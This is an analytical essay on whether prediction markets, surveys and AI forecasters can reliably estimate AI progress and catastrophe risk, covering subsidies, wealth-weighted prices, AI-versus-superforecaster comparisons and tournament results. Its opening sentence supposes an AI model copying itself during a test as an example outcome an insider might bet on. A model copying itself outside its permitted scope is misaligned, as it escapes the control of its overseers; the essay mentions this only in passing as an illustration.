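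An insider who trades to make money, rather than to manipulate the price, can improve the forecast. Suppose an employee of an AI company knows that a model has just copied itself in a test and buys contracts on that outcome. The employee moves the price toward the truth and collects part of the subsidy, but may be breaking the law or a contract. Outsiders lose money to the employee, and they will stop trading if they expect this to happen often. Insiders may also be able to change the result, for instance by delaying a test report past the market's deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions bettors who threatened journalists to suppress information that would have made them lose their bets, though it calls such stories rare.

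### How large a subsidy is enough?

Institutions that want an answer could pay to make trading worthwhile. *Designing Information Markets for Decision Making* (2005) gives a theoretical model in which decision-makers subsidize thinly traded markets to gather valuable information. In the model, linking the decision to the price also tends to increase trading.

The subsidy needed can be large when a condition is unlikely. Suppose a price stands at 15% when it should be 5%, the condition has a 10% chance, and an analyst would need $500 of research to discover the error. Under the logarithmic rule, correcting it earns an average of 0.051 × b if the market stands, or 0.0051 × b after allowing for the chance that the organizer voids it. The analyst breaks even only if b is about $98,600, which means a subsidy of about $68,000 for one pair of markets. If the condition fails, the organizer gets back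 the money set aside for that market, so the organizer's average cost would be below $7,000. Most funders could afford this for one question about a treaty, but few could for 250 cruxes.

A larger subsidy also makes manipulation more expensive, since the cost of moving a price rises in proportion to b. This isn't a complete defense because, as Rasooly and Rozzi point out, reversing the manipulation also becomes more expensive. Their model predicts that a price shock of a given size would last longer in a market where prices are very expensive to move, partly because traders would take such a large bet as a sign that the bettor knew something.

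The required subsidy falls with the cost of research, which AI systems could reduce. Astral Codex Ten describes using a commercial system, FutureSearch, to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. The system used 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. If research costs $8 instead of $500, the break-even subsidy in the example drops from about $68,000 to about $1,100.

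Some AI systems already trade at scale. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, partly by betting on hundreds of markets a week, more than any person could research in that time. The founder said the AI could not do this again because it had already taken most of the easy money. Profits that large suggest that many prices were wrong and that AI traders corrected some of them. But those markets paid out soon. AI traders would still have to wait for a payment due in 2040, and their research would not make an unlikely condition more likely to be met.

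### How good are AI forecasters?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its ten strongest bots with a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros). In the spring 2026 round, both teams answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and did not show them the Pros' forecasts. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half.

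The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the Pros' probability. Zero means a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
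| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Neither 2026 difference is statistically significant. That alone would not show that the teams are equal, but the 95% interval for the spring score (−4.87 to 2.37) rules out a gap like those of 2025. Individual people still did slightly better than individual bots. Four of the ten Pros outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a public tournament, in August 2026. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems.

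The claim of parity has been most disputed on ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI with superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose results there were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. In July 2026 the institute itself made the wider claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several systems were indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and one, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute added that the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

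In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied mainly that the humans had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although superforecasters do better in teams and with revision. This is a fair criticism of the benchmark, but the Metaculus comparison largely avoids it. The humans in that comparison forecast the same questions at the same time and could see each other's work, and the two teams still scored nearly the same.

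Good Judgment's other objection matters more for thin markets. ForecastBench shows participants a market price recorded ten days before their forecasts are due, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system that mostly repeats the price could score well without helping to correct a wrong price.

### Do they know anything the price doesn't?

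*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyzes 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts of market questions and calculates the score a participant would get by submitting the price it was shown as its forecast. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
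| Copy of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Each beats the price when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus defends doing so because other people had singled them out beforehand. That defense is weak for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on the same benchmark.

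*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a company preprint from June, reached a similar result across 25 rounds of the benchmark. The leading models added almost nothing to the price of a heavily traded market, and newer, larger models added no more than earlier ones. The superforecasters added far more in the one round for which their forecasts were public.

These findings concern markets whose prices were already good. A thin market leaves more room for improvement, and Dominus found that AI did best relative to the price where the price was least certain. But copying the price also does the most damage in a thin market. An AI that adopts the price is the extreme case in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a trader who relies entirely on the price and does nothing to correct it. Someone who spends $16 to raise a conditional price could then raise the AI's forecast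 too, and the two would seem to observers to confirm each other.

Organizers can reduce this risk by asking AI systems for forecasts before they see any price. ForecastBench's own models did badly without seeing prices, but they lacked the research tools of the better systems. The Metaculus bots nearly matched the Pros without seeing their answers, but the bots could search the web and may have found related prices there.

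Several AI forecasts that agree are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the systems learn from much of the same text and often run on the same underlying models. When Metaculus surveyed builders after the spring tournament, all ten of the highest-placed respondents were using a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5, nine of them the same one. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r, the average of N forecasts is only as accurate as

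N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.8, ten systems are worth 1.22 independent forecasters, and a thousand are worth 1.25. In the tournaments, adding bots to the team stopped helping at about ten. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far below the −0.26 of the top ten. Much of that decline must come from including weak bots, so it doesn't measure how far their errors overlap. Builders do treat overlap as a problem. The best open-source bot in the spring tournament included xAI's Grok because its errors differed from those of the other models.

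A thousand AI traders can therefore bring a lot of money and attention to a market without bringing a thousand independent opinions. They would be good at noticing that a price has jumped for no reason, that two conditional prices are inconsistent, or that a price does not reflect a published test result. They are much less likely to correct an error they all share, and a manipulator who learned how they search could plant false reports for all of them to find.

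AI systems could also answer conditional questions without a market. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking them directly what effect a policy would have, since they have no bet to protect. A trader's contract cannot express that question. Nobody could score the answer for a policy that governments don't choose, so its credibility would depend on the system's record on other questions. The blog's author asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, enforced by monitoring data centers. The answers were 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose allies are campaigning for such a treaty, was not persuaded to give up, arguing that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved reliable.

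## Whose beliefs a price reports

Traders who disagree still produce a single price, so anyone who reads it as a probability needs to know how the market combines their beliefs. In the simplest model, each trader bets to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over the long run. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

### From bets to a price

Suppose a trader with wealth w gives an event a probability of q, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs m. After buying x contracts, the trader will have w + x(1 − m) if the event happens and w − xm if it doesn't. A negative x is a bet against the event. The trader chooses x to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth:

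q × ln(w + x(1 − m)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xm)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w × (q − m) / (m(1 − m)).

The bet grows in proportion to the trader's wealth and to the distance between the trader's belief and the price. Somebody has to take the other side of every contract, so the values of x for all traders must add up to zero. The term m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

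m = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

The model assumes that no single trader can move the price, that nobody changes their mind after seeing it, and that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets.

Suppose concerned traders put the risk of an AI disaster at 15% and skeptics put it at 0.1%. If the concerned camp holds 80% of the money, the price is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 0.1% = 12%. If it holds 20%, the price is 3.1%. An observer who saw the price rise from 3.1% to 12% might look for bad news about AI, even though the only change was that richer concerned traders had joined the market.

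The formula also requires some very large bets. With $1,000 in the market and a price of 12%, the concerned camp stakes about $27 of its $800, while the skeptics stake $198 of their $200. Few people would risk nearly everything they have to win $27, however sure they were. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) also analyzes traders who stake only a fraction of what the formula recommends, as many do in practice. Each trader's weight in the price is then their wealth multiplied by that fraction. If the skeptics staked a tenth of the recommended amount and the concerned camp staked all of it, the price would rise from 12% to 14.6%.

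### Other attitudes to risk

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) considers traders who care only about their average winnings. Each trader spends their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. The price settles at the share of the money held by traders who think that price is too low. If the concerned camp has $50 of the $1,000, it can buy 1,000 contracts at 5 cents, and the skeptics' $950 buys 1,000 opposite contracts at 95 cents. The price is therefore 5%, even if the concerned camp puts the risk at 90%.

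Other traders are more cautious than the logarithmic formula implies. Economists measure caution with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for Manski's traders and 1 for traders who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) gives typical estimates of 0.5 to 1.5. The table applies the standard betting formulas to the same two camps, at 15% and 0.1%.

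| Concerned camp's share of the money | Price, coefficient 0 | Price, coefficient 1 | Price, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 12% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 15% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 15% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Gjerstad proved which way these differences run when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their average. Traders who don't mind risk pull the price toward 50%, and those with a risk-aversion coefficient above 1 push it away.

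The differences are usually small. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, simulated traders whose beliefs spanned ten percentage points, and the price was typically within a point of the average belief. They also compared market prices with 1.4 million forecasts from an American football contest. The prices were close to the average forecast, though slightly further from 50%. But they warn that prices track average belief less reliably near 0 or 1, when beliefs vary widely, and especially when beliefs form two clusters. The dispute over AI risk has all of these features. In the third row of the table, the same beliefs and money give prices that differ by a factor of more than 20.

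Manski also calculated that if traders care only about average winnings, a price of m implies that their average belief lies between m² and 2m − m². At a price of 4%, the range is 0.16% to 7.8%. Manski calls prices near zero very informative because the range is narrow in percentage points. But for this dispute the range is wide, because its upper end is 49 times its lower end.

An automated market maker doesn't remove the problem. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, a 2022 paper, finds that the price settles at a geometric mean of traders' beliefs if their appetite for risk does not grow with their wealth. If two such traders believed the probability was 15% and 0.1%, the price would be about 1.3%, compared with a plain average of 7.6%.

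### What refunds change

Refunds do not affect the weights in the basic model. If a trader gives the condition a probability of c, and the organizer returns the stake when the condition fails, the trader's expected logarithm of wealth is

c × [q × ln(w + x(1 − m)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xm)] + (1 − c) × ln w,

where q is now the probability of the event given the condition. The bet has no effect on the last term, and c merely multiplies everything else, so the best x is the same whether c is 1% or 90%. The price of a conditional contract is therefore the wealth-weighted average of traders' conditional probabilities. A dollar from someone who thinks a treaty almost impossible counts as much as a dollar from someone who expects one next year.

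This stops being true once tying up money has a cost. Traders who think the condition unlikely then have little reason to take part, so the two markets in a pair can attract different traders. Suppose half the traders expect a treaty and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% with or without it. The other half expect no treaty and put the risk at 2% either way. If each group trades only in the market whose condition it expects to be met, the price will be 10% with a treaty and 2% without one. The treaty will seem to multiply the risk by five, although none of the traders think it makes any difference.

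### How a market learns

The case for weighting beliefs by wealth is that people who forecast well should become richer. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the weighted average may then be more accurate than a simple one. Suppose two camps with equal money give an event probabilities of 60% and 20%, which sets the price at 40%. When the bets pay out, each camp's money is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the price implied for that outcome. If the event happens, the first camp's share of the money rises from 50% to 50% × 60/40 = 75%.

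| Result | First camp's share | Second camp's share | Next price, if the camps hold the same beliefs about a similar event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any result | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| The event happens | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| It does not happen | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| The organizer voids the market | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is exactly Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Each camp's share of the money behaves like the probability that the camp is right. In their simulation, 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs bet on 150 rounds of an event that had a 50% chance of happening in each round. No trader learned anything, yet the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened, because money moved to the traders whose beliefs were nearest to that share.

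They also prove that, whatever the results, the price's total logarithmic loss over a series of markets exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. If that trader started with 1%, the limit is 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per market over a thousand markets but 0.92 per market over five. A forecaster who answers 50% every time loses only 0.69 per market, so the guarantee is useless over five markets.

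When a market is voided, traders get their money back, so the better forecasters gain no weight. If every market on a subject is voided or never ends, the traders' weights stay as they were when trading opened. Those weights reflect how much people chose to deposit or could afford to, not how well they forecast.

Learning would also be lopsided in markets on AI disasters. Suppose the two camps start with equal money and assign probabilities of 15% and 0.1% to each of a series of independent, smaller disasters that traders would survive. The first disaster would give the concerned camp 99% of the money. If no disasters happened, the skeptics would gain slowly, and it would take 14 resolved markets to bring the concerned camp's share below 10%. If each market depended on a condition with a 10% chance of being met, traders would need about 140 markets to get those 14 results.

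Decision markets also leave some beliefs untested, because only the market on the chosen option resolves. If governments keep signing treaties, a camp that is badly wrong about what happens without one will never lose money on that error.

### Can outsiders correct a biased crowd?

Hanson's argument that anyone who sees a wrong price can profit by correcting it applies to outsiders too. Suppose a crowd with $100,000 unanimously puts a risk at 15%, and outsiders put it at 3%. A contract against the event costs 85 cents and is worth 97 cents to an outsider, who therefore expects a 14% return. That return shrinks as outsiders push the price down. If the market resolves in a year and savings accounts pay 4%, betting stops being worthwhile for them once the price falls to 6.7%. Outsiders who follow the logarithmic formula would also need $200,000, twice the crowd's money, to bring the price down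 to 7%.

If the bet counts only when a condition with a 10% chance is met, the first outsider's expected return falls to 1.4%. Outsiders would ignore any price below about 31%, so the crowd's price of 15% would remain even though everyone outside the crowd thought it absurd.

Outsiders are therefore most likely to correct a price when the error is large, the answer comes soon, the condition is likely to be met, and they can take out their winnings as money. Short-term real-money markets come closest to this. The AI forecasting companies that reported large profits on Kalshi are such outsiders, and one founder told Astral Codex Ten of beating both Kalshi and Polymarket by a wide margin. Manifold had about 10,000 active users when Rasooly and Rozzi ran their main experiment there, but users could cash out their winnings only as donations to charity, so hedge funds had no reason to trade there.

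AI traders may be less useful on conditional questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The forecasting experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters on these questions. Alexander also says prediction markets have been slow to offer conditional questions, partly because of the trouble with refunds and partly because sports gambling attracts more customers.

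### What different crowds say about AI

If prices merely reflect a community's beliefs, different communities should give different answers to the same question. The best data on this come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. The table shows results from two surveys that the institute ran between April and June 2026, in which nobody traded.

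| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year by which AI has an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share who expect AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

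The first row gives averages, and the next two give medians. Experts and superforecasters give similar answers to most questions, and the public differs from both. Superforecasters are the most likely to expect a major accident but also the most optimistic overall, while the public is the least likely to expect one and the least optimistic. It would therefore be hard to predict a group's answer to one of these questions from how optimistic it is about AI overall.

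The groups' estimates have also changed. In the nine months after panelists answered the question about impact in the summer of 2025, the experts' average rose by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, roughly halving the gap between them from 0.36 points to 0.17. The public's average rose by only 0.07. The experts and superforecasters had presumably seen the same AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised their estimates more, as we should expect when people share evidence. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found similar agreement between the two groups in late 2025. It also found that where they differ, the experts usually expect more progress.

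People can agree for bad reasons. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems, that year. AI solved one before the year ended. When two groups of forecasters make the same mistake, adding a market would help only if its traders had different information.

### When the panel judges its own question

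One LEAP question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, strictly speaking, about the panel's future opinion. Respondents give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave 80%. If the panel does agree, the median expert expects this to happen by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. Because those dates assume eventual agreement, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050, half of 80%.

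When judges settle a question about AI, forecasters' answers reflect their beliefs about the judges as well as about AI. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100 but thinks the panel of judges will fail to recognize it in one out of nine futures where it arrives. Another gives AGI a 60% chance and thinks the panel will always recognize it, but will also mistake something less for AGI in half of the futures where it doesn't arrive. Both should answer 80%, even though they disagree by 30 percentage points about AGI itself.

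titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found this confusion in the panel's first report. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The average expert said 23%, and the report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after titotal and another reader complained. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

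The institute's Ezra Karger defended asking people to predict what the panel will say. If a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, his forecast of his peers' answers is more useful than his own opinion, and researchers can reward accurate forecasts. That is a fair reason to include the question, but titotal's proposal to ask separately for people's own beliefs is better, because it would show how much of each answer concerns AI and how much concerns the panel.

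### Who turns up

Other crowds give very different answers, partly because organizers recruit them differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest, mostly after seeing it on X or in the site's newsletter. Of these, 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI is 20 years later, although their definition leaves out physical work. Three quarters of the AI Digest group gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

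A market that recruited its traders through the same newsletter would start with those traders' beliefs and money. Its price could be far above the LEAP experts' forecasts even if none of the traders had seen better evidence.

The evidence on who takes part in Metaculus and Manifold is weaker. A commenter on titotal's post describes Metaculus as heavily used by effective altruists and LessWrong readers, communities in which belief in near-term AGI is common, but gives no count of users. The same comment offers some evidence that Metaculus doesn't simply repeat that belief. Its users' median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, while LEAP's "slow progress" scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. However, the Metaculus question is harder to satisfy, because the LEAP scenario allows occasional human help.

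In September 2024, Manifold's price for extinction from AI before 2030 was 7%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert gives a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The experts' figure should be the higher of the two, because their question counts the death of a tenth of humanity and not only extinction. The gap could mean that Manifold's users hold different beliefs from the experts, but the 7% may be weak evidence of what those users believe, because nobody could collect on a correct bet on extinction. The two figures also date from different times.

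Real-money exchanges offer no good comparison either, because they rarely list long-term or conditional questions about AI risk. There are good theoretical reasons to suspect that prices reflect the beliefs of a particular community, and the AI Digest survey shows how much recruitment can change the answers. But nobody has properly tested this suspicion by running the same conditional market with two differently recruited groups.

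The institute's new dashboard adds another crowd, made up of leading AI models that regularly forecast catastrophic risks. Their forecasts will be cheap and frequent, but the models draw on what the human crowds wrote, so agreement between the models and those crowds would be weak confirmation.

### Markets against averages of the same people

Comparisons between markets and surveys usually involve different people, so a difference in accuracy could come from the participants rather than the method. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, avoided this problem by using the same people for both. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers in a forecasting tournament to a prediction market on world events. Before placing an order, each trader had to state the probability that the event would happen. The comparison covers 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed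 open for 102 days on average.

The table shows the average Brier score, which measures squared error. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Average of the most recent fifth | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for people with better records | 0.217 |
| The same, moved closer to 0% or 100% | 0.210 |
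| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the 0.210 version | 0.210 |

The market clearly did better than a simple average of the traders' stated beliefs. After the researchers applied all their adjustments, which they had tuned on earlier years of the tournament, the stated beliefs did at least as well as the price, with no statistically significant difference between the two (p = 0.15). A combination of the two did significantly better than the price alone (p = 0.004) and beat it on 85% of the questions. The traders evidently knew things they told the researchers but did not fully express in their bets.

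The result does not show that a survey can replace a market. Participants saw the current price and the open orders before they stated a belief, so their answers could draw on information already in the market. The market may also have been weaker than usual, because traders competed for status and received a $250 gift card for taking part, not for making profits. But participants got no reward for stating accurate beliefs either, and their answers were still useful.

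For AI risk, the most important step in the table is the improvement from 0.249 to 0.217, which came from giving more weight to people with good records. A market does the same by moving money to the traders who were right. Both methods need questions that resolve. For a catastrophe by 2100, a survey organizer can still weight people by their records on other questions, and can publish the result with and without those weights. In a market, traders' influence also depends on money they made elsewhere, but observers can't see how much of it came from good forecasting and how much from a well-paid job.

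### Telling pooled information from shared priors

A price of 5% could mean that traders have combined separate evidence, or that they all held the same view before trading. To help distinguish these cases, an organizer can ask traders for private forecasts before they see any price, then compare those forecasts with the market price. Suppose two traders both started at 2%, and independent evidence raised each of them to 5%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence should estimate about 12%, which is higher than either forecast. A price that settles outside the range of the private forecasts therefore suggests that traders are learning from each other. If the price stays at the wealth-weighted average of the forecasts, the market has probably just averaged the traders' opinions. The test can mislead if traders count the same evidence twice, so the organizer should also ask what evidence each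 trader relied on.

Written reasons can reveal disagreements between people who give similar forecasts. In LEAP's late-2025 survey, people who made similar forecasts about technology companies sometimes had opposite explanations. Some thought that high valuations and rapid construction of data centers were signs of a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue without more staff. A market price would not have shown this disagreement. If traders who give the same price all cite the same few essays, they probably share a prior, and adding more traders like them will not add information.

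Changing the crowd while keeping the evidence the same is a stronger test. An organizer could run the same conditional market separately for two groups, such as safety researchers and superforecasters, and give both the same documents. If the two prices differ at first and converge as the groups exchange evidence, the original gap came at least partly from differences in information.

Exchanges could also publish where the money behind a price came from. On a question about AI accidents, they could report how much belongs to traders who profited on earlier AI questions, and how much is new deposits or sign-up bonuses. They could then recalculate the price with every trader weighted equally. If that lowered the price from 5% to 1%, observers would know that a few large accounts had produced most of the apparent risk, and could check whether those traders had made their money by forecasting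 correctly.

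## Whether accuracy on near-term questions shows who is right about the long term

Traders who made money by forecasting AI progress can bet their winnings in a market on AI catastrophe, so being right about progress gives them more influence over the market's estimate of catastrophe. People reason the same way without a market when they defer to superforecasters, or to whoever correctly predicted the last few years of AI. The argument is that near-term questions get clear answers, that these answers show who forecasts AI better, and that the better forecasters deserve more trust about catastrophe.

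### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test of this argument is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts as participants. They began by forecasting alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organizers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued and revised their forecasts again. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

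The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined, including AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on their own subjects | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for persuasion. The experts may also have been an unusual sample. Readers pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

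### The questions settled by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
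| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave the four results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, and these ratios multiply to about 65 to 1. If the two groups had started with equal money and bet against each other on all four results, using the logarithmic betting formula, the experts would have ended with over 98% of the money. But that calculation treats the results as independent, and all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so it may be fairer to count them as one result. With a single bet at the average ratio of 2.8 to 1, the experts would have ended with 74%.

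Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Generally expecting technology to advance quickly would have made a forecaster more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on these.

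Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

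Near-term accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the existential risks the institute examined, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

### How much a correlation near zero rules out

If the dropout rates applied to everyone who enrolled, about 108 people stayed to the end. In a group that size, chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.19, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. That is the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a study of this size can easily miss a weak relationship.

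Noisy measurements make a real relationship look weaker still. A standard formula gives the size of this effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates)

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a perfect measurement. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, the accuracy scores have a reliability of 0.4, and the risk estimates have a reliability of 0.8. The accuracy scores are less reliable because luck matters a lot over 38 questions. The expected measured correlation is then 0.17, and a study of 108 people would fail to detect it more than half the time.

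Even 0.8 may be too high for the risk estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their answers were about a million times lower. Commenting on the institute's announcement, an employee said he or she expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would change the estimates greatly.

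The test is also weak because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so they did little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. And an error about the price of hydrogen is weak evidence of how well someone understands AI. A correlation based only on AI questions would be more relevant, but it would rest on fewer results, several of which had the same cause.

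Superforecasters in this tournament were no more accurate than the experts overall, and they were less accurate about AI. This counts against a popular argument for the skeptical side, that superforecasters must be right about extinction because they are better forecasters. It doesn't vindicate the experts either, because participants who gave high risk estimates were no more accurate than those who gave low ones. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, which would favor the skeptics if that skill were a sign of reliability. But the skill may mostly reflect knowledge of what other forecasters think.

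An older finding from the same tournament is that the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term indicators. This is a more basic problem, because when two people give an event the same probability, its outcome can't show which of them forecasts better.

### Who was too slow, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

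| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
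| AI solves a famous open math problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most. The scoring is limited because he chose which forecasts to discuss and several concern the same underlying progress. It also includes a success for the forecasters who expected slower progress, most of whom correctly predicted no large effect on national output or employment by now.

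Forecasters known for expecting fast progress have missed in both directions. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Meanwhile, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project's more aggressive forecasts, moved his own median date from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

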